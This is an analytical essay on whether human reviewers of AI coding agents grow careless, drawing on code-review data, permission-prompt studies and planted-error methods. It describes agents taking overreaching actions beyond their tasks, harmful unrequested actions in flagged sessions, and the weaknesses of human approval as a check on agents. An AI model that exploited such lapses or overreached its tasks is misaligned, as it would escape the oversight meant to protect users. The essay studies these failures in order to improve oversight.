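The timing of the rise doesn't clearly favour habituation. Habituation is usually fastest at first, yet approvals barely changed over the first four tenths of experience (27.9%, 27.1%, 30.0% and 28.1%) and rose mainly after that. The late rise doesn't fit learning well either, since early evidence should change a reviewer's mind most. Combining people with ten reviews and people with hundreds may have obscured the pattern. But the median reviewer had written only 17 reviews, each of different code, which is little repetition for forming a reflex.

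### The language of the comments

Yu and colleagues followed up on the same 400 people in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, testing whether reviewers' comments became less careful. They expected comments to become vaguer and more repetitive before approvals rose, which would give managers an early warning.

The researchers analysed 10,104 comments on lines of code and found no such decline. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth of experience and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers' vocabulary stayed about as varied, and they referred as often to specific pieces of code and were about as likely to ask a question or propose an action. The results were similar when the researchers compared only comments of similar length.

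This also clarifies why the number of words per review fell by 28% in the first study. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments did not get shorter. Approvals, comment counts and word counts are therefore much less independent as evidence of falling effort than they seem.

The unchanged language of the comments is some evidence against reviewers having become careless about everything. But people comment on changes they have looked at, and the changes they approve unread leave no text to analyse. The result would fit a reviewer who sensibly inspects only risky changes, and also one who reads whatever arrives when they have time.

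Changes in the approval rate helped predict later changes in how specific the reviewers' comments were, the opposite of the order Yu and colleagues had expected. They used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help predict another beyond what that other series' own past can predict. There was little sign that changes in specificity helped predict later changes in the approval rate, so a team that watched its reviewers' language for an early warning would probably get it too late.

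I would not rely much on the exact timing. The researchers divided each reviewer's record into 50 steps, but the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the order depends heavily on the most active people. Specificity also had no overall trend, so approvals predicted its ups and downs rather than a lasting decline.

### A detector of drift

The follow-up also introduced what Yu and colleagues call a "habituation classifier". It uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The classifier takes five consecutive comments by one reviewer, compares them with that person's first five, and predicts whether they come from the early or late half of that person's comments.

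The researchers trained the classifier to recognise late comments, which are not necessarily careless. A reviewer who became stricter, moved to a different part of the project or began reviewing another type of change would also write differently. Yu and colleagues found that the mix of topics in the comments did change with experience. They chose the "late" label so that the classifier would not simply reproduce the approval rate, and they acknowledge that nobody has checked it against real cases of habituation.

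The classifier is also not very accurate. It scored 0.74 on F1, which combines the share of late groups it identifies with the share of its "late" predictions that are correct. Always guessing "late" would score 0.71. The classifier recognised 88% of the late groups but only about 38% of the early ones.

Even that may overstate what the classifier learned. If each group starts one comment after the previous one, each reviewer's first group is identical to the reference, and the next four share comments with it. With 237 reviewers and 8,039 groups, these five groups per reviewer would make up about a third of early groups. If the researchers included them in the test, the classifier could have recognised many early groups from the overlap alone.

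A separate test gives better evidence that people's comments drifted. The average distance between a reviewer's early and late comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the researchers shuffled the same comments. Some of this difference may arise because people write several comments in a row about one change, and shuffling separates them. Researchers would have to show that drift predicts missed faults before using it as a measure of care.

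### What the two studies establish

The 400 reviewers approved agents' code more often and requested changes less often as they gained experience. General leniency and smaller pull requests do not explain this well. Nobody has shown that more faults got through, and the data can't separate the effects of better code, better instructions, learned trust and reflex. The agents have changed a lot since the data ended in July 2025, so the size of the rise may be different now.

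This uncertainty affects what a team should do. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval trends alongside data on later defects. Rotation could interrupt a habit, but it would also replace reviewers who had learned where an agent tends to fail. The defect data would be useful whichever explanation is right.

Auditing long runs of approvals would produce many false alarms. A reviewer who approves 71% of the time has about a 3% chance of approving in ten decisive reviews in a row. At an approval rate of 88%, the chance is about 28%, even if the reviewer reads every line.

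## Measuring effort and where it is spent

In *Habituation at the Gate*, the main evidence of falling effort was that reviewers left fewer comments as they gained experience. But a person can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it. The other common measures of scrutiny have gaps too:

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Objections, questions and instructions | Careful reading that ends in silent approval |
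| Elapsed time | Time from request to decision | How much of that time went on reading |
| Reading time | Time with the output on screen | Whether the reviewer was looking at it |
| Files opened | Which parts the reviewer called up | How closely they read them, and checks outside the review tool |
| Eye movements | Where the reviewer looked, and for how long | Whether they understood what they saw |
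| Self-report | What reviewers believe they do | Whatever they never noticed, forgot or would rather not admit |

A count of comments must exclude those written by software. Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote about 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects. About 61% of those pull requests had no recorded review, though somebody may have read them before merging.

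Most measures of "review time" record elapsed time. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists common definitions, such as the time from a review request to the first feedback or to the final decision. Both include any time the change spent in a queue. Reading time is a better measure and is not hard to collect. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Meta tracks how long its engineers look at each review page, and the company SmartBear's review tool has done so since 2006 to find people who approve too quickly for the size of the change. Reading time works best for catching extremes, such as 500 lines approved after ten seconds, which is too short to read them. Ten minutes on screen is harder to interpret because it may include a break.

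Eye tracking shows whether the person was looking. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying which participants saw the label on each passage. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, or about 15 extra seconds for one 25-line passage. Many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. Closer reading usually means the eyes move in shorter jumps, but the jumps were about the same length on labelled and unlabelled code. The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not count how many each person found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

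People can also look at a fault and miss it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment by Kundel and Nodine in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules. The radiologist never looked at the nodule in about 30% of the errors, looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds in 25%, and looked at it for longer in 45%. An eye tracker would therefore have recorded a look at the nodule in about 70% of the errors.

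### Testing where the effort goes

Since learned reliability and reflex both reduce total effort, it is more useful to compare the effort spent on risky and routine outputs.

Suppose a reviewer gets 40 outputs a day, 10 of them risky, and at first spends 3 minutes on each. If they learn that the routine outputs are reliable, they might still inspect every risky output but only one in ten routine ones. If approval becomes a reflex, they might spend a minute on each output, risky or routine. If instead the number of outputs doubles, they might properly inspect only every other one.

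| | Outputs per day | Minutes per risky output | Minutes per routine output | Total minutes | Share of time on risky outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 3 | 3 | 120 | 25% |
| Learned reliability | 40 | 3 | 0.3 | 39 | 77% |
| Reflex | 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 25% |
| Overload | 80 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 120 | 25% |

The minutes per output are averages that include skipped outputs. Learning and reflex both cut total review time by about two-thirds, but only learning shifts effort toward the risky outputs. The overloaded reviewer spends as much time as before and inspects half the outputs. If they inspected the risky ones first, those would take up 50% of their time, which might look like learning, but the total would still be 120 minutes.

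People can change where they spend effort without changing the total. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms both with and without an AI system that scored suspicious areas. Reading took about 30 seconds either way. With the AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. They were also better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

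In that experiment, the AI mostly directed attention to the right places. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of what happens when it doesn't. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, readers looked at the cancers less, and their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Their effort followed the AI's incorrect estimate of the risk, so an investigator who used the AI's own scores to decide which cases were risky would have concluded that these readers were well calibrated.

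The investigator should therefore grade the risk of each request before looking at the reviewer's decisions, using an independent criterion such as whether the command can delete data. Extra attention to risky requests is better evidence of learning if they look the same as routine ones, because a developer who clicks through grey boxes by reflex may still stop at a red one.

### A company where the review load doubled

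He et al. had the records of 802 developers at the software company whose management asked in June 2025 for twice the output with the help of AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

The researchers call a review "substantive" if it includes a comment written by a person. The share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%. The share with only silent approvals stayed near 50%, and the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Here are the same figures for an imaginary team of 10 reviewers that starts with 100 pull requests:

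| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Substantive reviews per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silent approvals per reviewer | 5.0 | 9.7 |

The share of pull requests with a substantive review nearly halved, but each reviewer did about as many of these reviews as before. In the company's own figures, the median reviewer likewise wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

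People seem to have had time for a fixed number of careful reviews, and the additional changes got a silent approval or no human review. They hadn't gained much time for reviewing, since they were active on only about one more day a month and were writing about twice as many pull requests themselves.

Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%, but the number of commented reviews held steady. A fixed budget predicts that steady number. Habituation could also produce it, but only if the number of reviews per person happened to grow by just enough to offset the falling share.

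The delays are also consistent with reviewers being short of time. He et al. measured the time from first commit to merge or closure for pull requests that received a substantive review. The 90th percentile rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Reviewers who had merely stopped paying attention would have had no reason to take longer. People also left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This is some evidence against a habit of approving AI code in particular without thought, though the AI-written changes may have been harder.

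Human review declined partly because the company delegated some of it to software. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers' habits can't explain why those changes never reached them. AI reviewers may also have raised points that a person would otherwise have made, so some silent approvals may have been less careless than they seem. Whether this delegation was sensible depends on how many faults the AI reviewers caught, which He and colleagues did not measure.

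The reviewers in 2026 were not all the same people as in 2025, which could distort the comparison. But when the researchers compared the same developers before and after they adopted AI tools, silent approvals again rose faster than substantive reviews. More seriously, nobody compared risky changes with routine ones. If people saved their three careful reviews a month for the riskiest code, the company lost much less protection than the fall from 39% to 21% suggests.

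### Why reverts say little about quality

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly at the company. This is only weak evidence that lighter review did no harm, because developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem, and often they fix the problem instead. In the GitHub data, Codex had the fewest reversions but the most verified fixes.

Rapid growth also makes the revert rate look lower. The company's output grew by roughly 9% a month on average. If developers took a month to revert a bad change, each month's reverts would come from the previous month's smaller output, but the rate would divide them by the current month's larger total. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times.

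Even a perfectly measured revert rate could stay flat while people caught fewer faults, if the code improved or automated reviewers caught more. He et al. treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that reverts miss many defects and changes that make the code harder to maintain. That seems about right, because a change that broke the product would probably have shown up in the reverts, but a hidden security hole might not have.

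### Approving less and interrupting more

Reviewers can also shift their effort from approving actions to watching the agent work. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions for new users to over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

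This is plausible, but it may require very different interruption rates in automatically approved sessions and the rest. Suppose each rate is fixed and both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the change from 20% to 40% automatic approval to raise interruptions from 5% to 9% on its own, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatically approved sessions and only 1% in the others. The study does not give the two rates separately, but Anthropic could easily check them.

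The users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other new users from the start. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day. Suppose a tenth of new users are enthusiasts who use automatic approval in 40% of their sessions from the start, and everyone else uses it in 18%. The average for new users is then about 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%, even though nobody has changed their behavior. Looking back at the first 50 sessions of the people who later reached 750 would show whether this happened.

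Longer turns could also explain the rise in interruptions. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can work longer, giving the user more time to interrupt. If the chance of interrupting is the same every minute, turns need to be only about 1.8 times as long for the rate to rise from 5% to 9%. The median turn across all users lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the study does not give turn lengths by experience. Interruptions per minute would be a better measure of how closely people were watching.

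Anthropic offers two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also requires approval by default, so new users may approve actions by hand just because they haven't changed the settings yet.

Interruptions are an uneven measure of oversight. About 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The data would look the same whether those users watched closely and saw nothing wrong or weren't watching at all.

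Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate is some evidence that the system improved, which fits learned reliability better than habit, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

The study also roughly tests where reviewers spend their effort. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Calibrated reviewers might still produce this pattern, even though it seems to be the reverse of what they should do, because complex tasks are not necessarily risky (writing a compiler is hard but usually harmless) and involve so many steps that approving each one becomes impractical.

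### What developers say about their own checking

Usage data can't show why somebody clicked "approve". For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they handle AI agents' requests for permission and then surveyed 115. About 34% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. About 42% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything".

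Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and warn against software that treats them as a lasting preference. The warning is sensible, but their participants also described learning, with about 32% saying they watched an agent less after it had performed reliably. One interviewee gave nearly every kind of reason: there were too many requests to go through, they were so similar that "I stopped caring", the agent had done well several times, and it was working in a controlled environment. A single explanation would probably not account for this person's approvals.

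The survey also suggests that people put more effort into checking riskier requests. About 77% said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain extra privileges.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. About 21% often did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools, so developers reviewed the riskier requests modestly more closely. But those who worked on safety-critical systems reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds. Among people who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

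Both surveys may be right. Salerno and colleagues asked people to compare risky requests with their own routine ones, while Wu and colleagues compared different people. Developers in risky jobs could give their most dangerous requests extra attention and still be less careful overall than developers in less risky jobs.

The way people answer surveys could explain part of the second result. A respondent who tends to tick more boxes and choose higher ratings would appear both more aware of incidents and more careless. Heavy users may also hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents made little difference to the result.

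Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code were only slightly less likely than other developers to often approve at least one kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%). A person may read every line of a proposed change after letting the agent run any command to produce it. An investigator should therefore measure review of code and review of actions separately.

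Self-reports also depend on the question asked. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 48% said they read permission requests carefully, but 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. People can also report less trust without reporting different checks. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but respondents reported a similar range of checks for both.

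When people admit to carelessness, they are more believable than when they claim to have taken care, because carelessness is embarrassing to admit. The reasons they give for approving requests deserve less weight, because someone who clicked through fifty requests without thinking may later say sincerely that the agent had earned their trust.

Many teams have little other evidence, since only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. Such a team could pick a few approvals at random each week and ask the reviewer, within minutes of each approval, what the output did. A reviewer who can't answer probably didn't read the output.

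## Planting known errors and counting how many are caught

An investigator can measure a reviewer's detection rate directly by planting known faults among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewer stops. Adding outputs already verified as sound, and counting how many the reviewer rejects, gives the false rejection rate. Asking a reviewer what an output did can show whether they read it, but not whether they would have noticed a fault.

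In the earlier worked example, three different histories fitted the same rise in approvals from 80% to 87.5%. The investigator could tell them apart with 100 planted faults and 100 sound controls at each date:

| What happened | Planted faults stopped | Sound controls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The system improved | 80, then 80 | 5, then 5 |
| A wary reviewer learned to accept sound outputs | 80, then 80 | 13, then 5 |
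| The reviewer began approving 37.5% of outputs unread | 80, then 50 | 5, then 3 |

The investigator can also work out the real error rate from the log by putting the measured rates, instead of assumed ones, into the formula from epidemiology.

The detection rate can also fall because a reviewer has sensibly stopped reading routine outputs. Such a reviewer will still catch faults in dangerous outputs, so the investigator should plant faults in those as well as in trivial ones.

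### How to plant errors

A study of radiologists is a good model for this method. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary work of 14 breast-imaging specialists at a US hospital over nine months. Each mammogram appeared once, under an invented name, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one as a test.

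Planted errors should resemble the ones the system produces. Evans and colleagues chose cancers of different types and levels of difficulty, including some that a radiologist had missed when the patient was first screened. A software team could similarly reintroduce old bugs from its own project.

The detection rate can depend heavily on which faults are planted. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or block an AI agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about 12% of obviously destructive commands. But they approved one command 65% of the time because it had a familiar name, although they could have seen from the log above it that it would send data to an outside server. A team that planted only obvious faults would overestimate how well its reviewers catch faults in general. If it planted easier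 faults in the second year than in the first, its reviewers would seem to have improved.

The investigator should use a computer to set when each planted fault appears. If a manager sets the times by hand, the tests may all fall on quiet mornings, or reviewers may learn when to expect them. The investigator should also record the queue length and how many outputs the reviewer had already handled that day, to help separate the effects of workload from those of repetition.

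A planted fault must not take effect when someone approves it. Evans and colleagues kept their invented patients out of the official records, and told a radiologist that a case was a test only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. For an agent's commands, the software can change the text shown on the screen but leave the command it runs unchanged. For code, it can block the merge automatically, which is safer than relying on someone to remember which changes were planted.

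The number of planted faults needed depends on the size of the change the investigator wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two detection rates, *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% significance level, the formula is:

planted faults per group = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Telling a 60% catch rate from a 40% one takes about 95 planted errors per group (7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04). Detecting a fall from 80% to 50%, as in the worked example, takes 36, and detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes 385.

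If a reviewer handles 40 outputs a day and the investigator plants one fault per 50 outputs, the reviewer needs almost 120 working days to see 95 faults. Ten reviewers together would see that many in 12 days. Each would see only nine or ten, so the investigator would have enough data to judge the team but far too little to judge an individual.

The investigator also needs reliable evidence that the controls are sound. Evans and colleagues used mammograms from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterward. A software team could use old changes that have run for a long time without trouble. Because reviewers reject few sound outputs, the investigator may need more controls than faults. Detecting a fall in the wary reviewer's rejection rate for sound outputs from 13.3% to 5% would take about 185 controls in each period.

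### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

A reviewer can catch more faults just by becoming more suspicious of everything. In the browser game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones from the willingness to stop them. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of being faulty. These impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound outputs and one for faulty outputs. The reviewer stops any output whose impression is stronger than a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres, and a higher criterion means more reluctance to stop an output.

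sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

In the mammogram study, for example, six of the radiologists read all 100 test cases in a laboratory session nine months after the hospital phase. Half of those cases had cancer, compared with about 1% in ordinary work.

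| | Ordinary work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 88% |
| False rejection rate | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion | 0.16 | −0.28 |

For ordinary work, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(20%) is −0.842. The sensitivity is their difference, 1.37, and the criterion is their average with the sign reversed, 0.16.

The radiologists were more reluctant to call a mammogram abnormal in ordinary work, and they may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. With only 50 cancers and 50 controls in the hospital phase, chance could easily explain the difference in sensitivity but is much less likely to explain the shift in criterion.

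When a reviewer starts approving outputs without reading them, their sensitivity falls and their criterion rises. In the worked example, sensitivity falls from 2.49 to 1.86 and the criterion rises from 0.40 to 0.93. If only the criterion rises, the reviewer is probably still reading but wants stronger evidence before stopping an output.

### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest planted-error study of people approving an AI agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

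Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so it is unclear which part of their judgement changed. Suppose they rejected 3% of safe commands early in a session. If they still rejected 3% later, their sensitivity fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if they rejected only 0.5% later, their sensitivity did not change, and the whole decline in dangerous commands caught came from a higher criterion for rejecting a command. Including some commands known to be safe, and counting how many the testers rejected early and late in the session, would have shown which had changed.

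Anthropic reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, so they do not approve everything. The difference fits habituation, since permission prompts look much more alike than plans do. It fits learned reliability just as well if plans need changes much more often than commands do. People may also reject a sound plan because they have thought of something they would prefer.

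The approval rate for prompts seems to have risen from 93%, the figure given in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, to 97% five months later. If the two figures are comparable, rejections more than halved, from 7% to 3%. But Anthropic does not give the period or the group of users behind either figure, and it may have counted different kinds of requests. If one in nine of the requests in the March figure were plans, users who approved 61% of plans and 97% of other requests would have produced the same 93% (0.89 × 97% + 0.11 × 61%).

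The prompts that reach people also changed. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These changes should have lowered the approval rate, because they removed routine commands and the least cautious users from the count. If 100 prompts included 7 rejections, and new rules removed 50 that people would have approved, the approval rate would fall from 93% to 86%. Perhaps the agent improved enough to outweigh this effect, or people became much more lenient with the remaining prompts, but the two percentages aren't enough to tell which.

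### Did repetition cause the misses?

The decline over a session seems to support Anthropic's view that many people approve prompts by reflex. But the testers might also have learned that the commands were safe.

Suppose reading a command takes 5 seconds and always reveals a danger, and approving a dangerous command would mean losing 8 hours of work. Reading is then worthwhile if the risk is above a checking threshold of 5 ÷ 28,800, or 1 in 5,760. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are (a Beta(1, 1) prior) should estimate the risk at 1 in 52 after 50 safe prompts, which is about 110 times the threshold. They could stop reading only after 5,758 safe prompts in a row.

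Professional testers presumably start with some idea of the risk. If they thought 1 command in 10,000 was dangerous, they would be right not to read any of the commands. But another 50 safe prompts would lower their estimate only to 1 in 10,050, so learning would not explain why they stopped fewer dangerous commands later. With 8 hours at stake, the decline looks more like a reflex.

The testers, however, were working in somebody else's test environment and did not stand to lose 8 hours. If a bad decision made them lose only the equivalent of four minutes, the threshold would be 1 in 48, and a person who began with no idea of the risk could reasonably stop reading after 47 safe prompts, although doing so on a company's live database would be reckless. The reported decline had become severe at around that number of prompts.

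The early and late rates also come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been the fastest clickers from the start. They may also have been tired, or had longer to notice that nothing in the environment mattered. Showing each tester one dangerous command early and another late would have avoided comparing different people, but catching the first would probably have made them more careful.

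About 83% of testers missed the command even early in a session. If testers had kept stopping 17% of the commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for only 36 of the 910 misses, or about 4%. Testers may have brought a habit from earlier work, assumed the environment was harmless, or failed to recognise the danger.

Inability to recognise danger is probably not the main reason. Players of the browser game knew to look for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players missed more towards the end of a run, but the author suggests they may have been rushing as time ran out. But the game was not a controlled experiment, and its players and commands were different. A better test would warn some of the testers to watch for dangerous commands and see how many they stopped.

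Results from real work would avoid the problem of low stakes but are harder to interpret. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. People with their own work at risk evidently let some harmful actions through, but Anthropic does not report how many they stopped.

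### An experiment with overreaching actions

Other people have done much better at stopping an agent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an imaginary AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

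Of the 113 participants, 34 had to approve or deny every action. They approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions (96 of 238) and stopped about 60%, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. They also approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they were not just denying everything. Their sensitivity was about 1.8.

The conditions were much more favourable. There were only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of them should have been refused. The participants' only task was to supervise the assistant, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done.

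Overreach is also less clearly a fault than a destructive command is. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call lowers the approval rate for overreach from 40% to 32%. Someone who approves an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy may want the insurance. Planted errors work best when the reviewer would agree afterwards that they were errors.

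Yan also tested two designs with fewer prompts. In one, an AI model approved eight of the actions and left the rest to the participant. In the other, participants first wrote rules for which kinds of action the assistant could always take, could never take or had to ask about.

| Design | Average prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
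| Participant decides on every action | 18 | 39% | 40.3% |
| Model approves some actions | 10 | 70% | 46.1% |
| Participant writes rules first | 10.9 | 52% | 66.8% |

Approval of overreaching actions was highest among people who had written rules, even though their design showed them fewer prompts. This suggests that too many prompts were not the main reason people approved these actions. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. However, the designs differed in several ways, and the people with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to decide case by case. An 18-action day is also too short to build up much fatigue.

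Before the simulated day, participants in the rules group said they would never allow certain actions. When 56 of those actions later came up as prompts, they approved 24. Comparing approvals with participants' own earlier statements means researchers don't have to decide what counts as a fault, but people may change their minds when they see a request in context.

### Why people miss rare faults

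Dangerous commands were much rarer in Anthropic's study than overreaching actions were in Yan's, which may explain part of the gap. People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

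Professionals are affected too, as the mammogram study showed. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which newly trained airport screeners examined X-rays of five sets of bags. Banned items were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at spotting them in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

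The frequency of each type of fault matters as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study based on a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a code reviewer might keep catching common formatting mistakes but miss a security hole that appears once a year.

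The best-supported explanation is a shift in the decision criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (a standardised effect of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.

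A reviewer who has correctly learned that faults are rare should be somewhat slower to suspect them, so a higher criterion can be sensible. In the mammogram study, the odds against cancer were even in the laboratory and about 99 to 1 in ordinary work. If the radiologists had considered each kind of mistake as bad in one setting as in the other, their best criterion would have risen by about 2.6 (the natural logarithm of 99, divided by a sensitivity of 1.79). Their actual criterion rose by 0.44. However, missing a cancer is far worse in a real patient than in a test, which is a good reason to keep the criterion low.

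Another explanation is that people who keep giving the same answer can start giving it too quickly, almost by reflex. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this as a motor response bias, in which searchers report that nothing is there before they have noticed the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for either rare or common targets. People may also give up a search sooner when they seldom find anything.

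These explanations call for different remedies. A reviewer whose criterion for flagging a fault is too high needs to know how much harm a missed fault does. A reviewer who responds too quickly might benefit from a chance to correct a decision, and one whose mind wanders might benefit from a break.

Feedback does not necessarily help. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they were right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, which may have strengthened their expectation. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get such immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the effect on them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more borderline cases as targets when real ones become rare. Reviewers who did this would reject more sound outputs as the system got better.

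The low-prevalence effect also means that a better system can make its reviewers worse at catching faults. Suppose the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 60% because faults have become rare. The faulty outputs that reviewers approve still fall from 4% of all outputs to 0.8%. The drop in detection therefore does not show that the rise in approvals was undeserved.

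### Threat images at airports

Airport security has planted errors in screeners' everyday work for years. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, and tells screeners when they have found one. Many countries require it. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, American screeners who find less than a secret target percentage of the images in a month can be sent for retraining.

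Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of the fake images used in baggage screening have visual flaws or show implausible scenes. Screeners who learned to spot the flaws would score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Code reviewers could likewise tell that a bug was planted if its formatting did not match the rest of the code.

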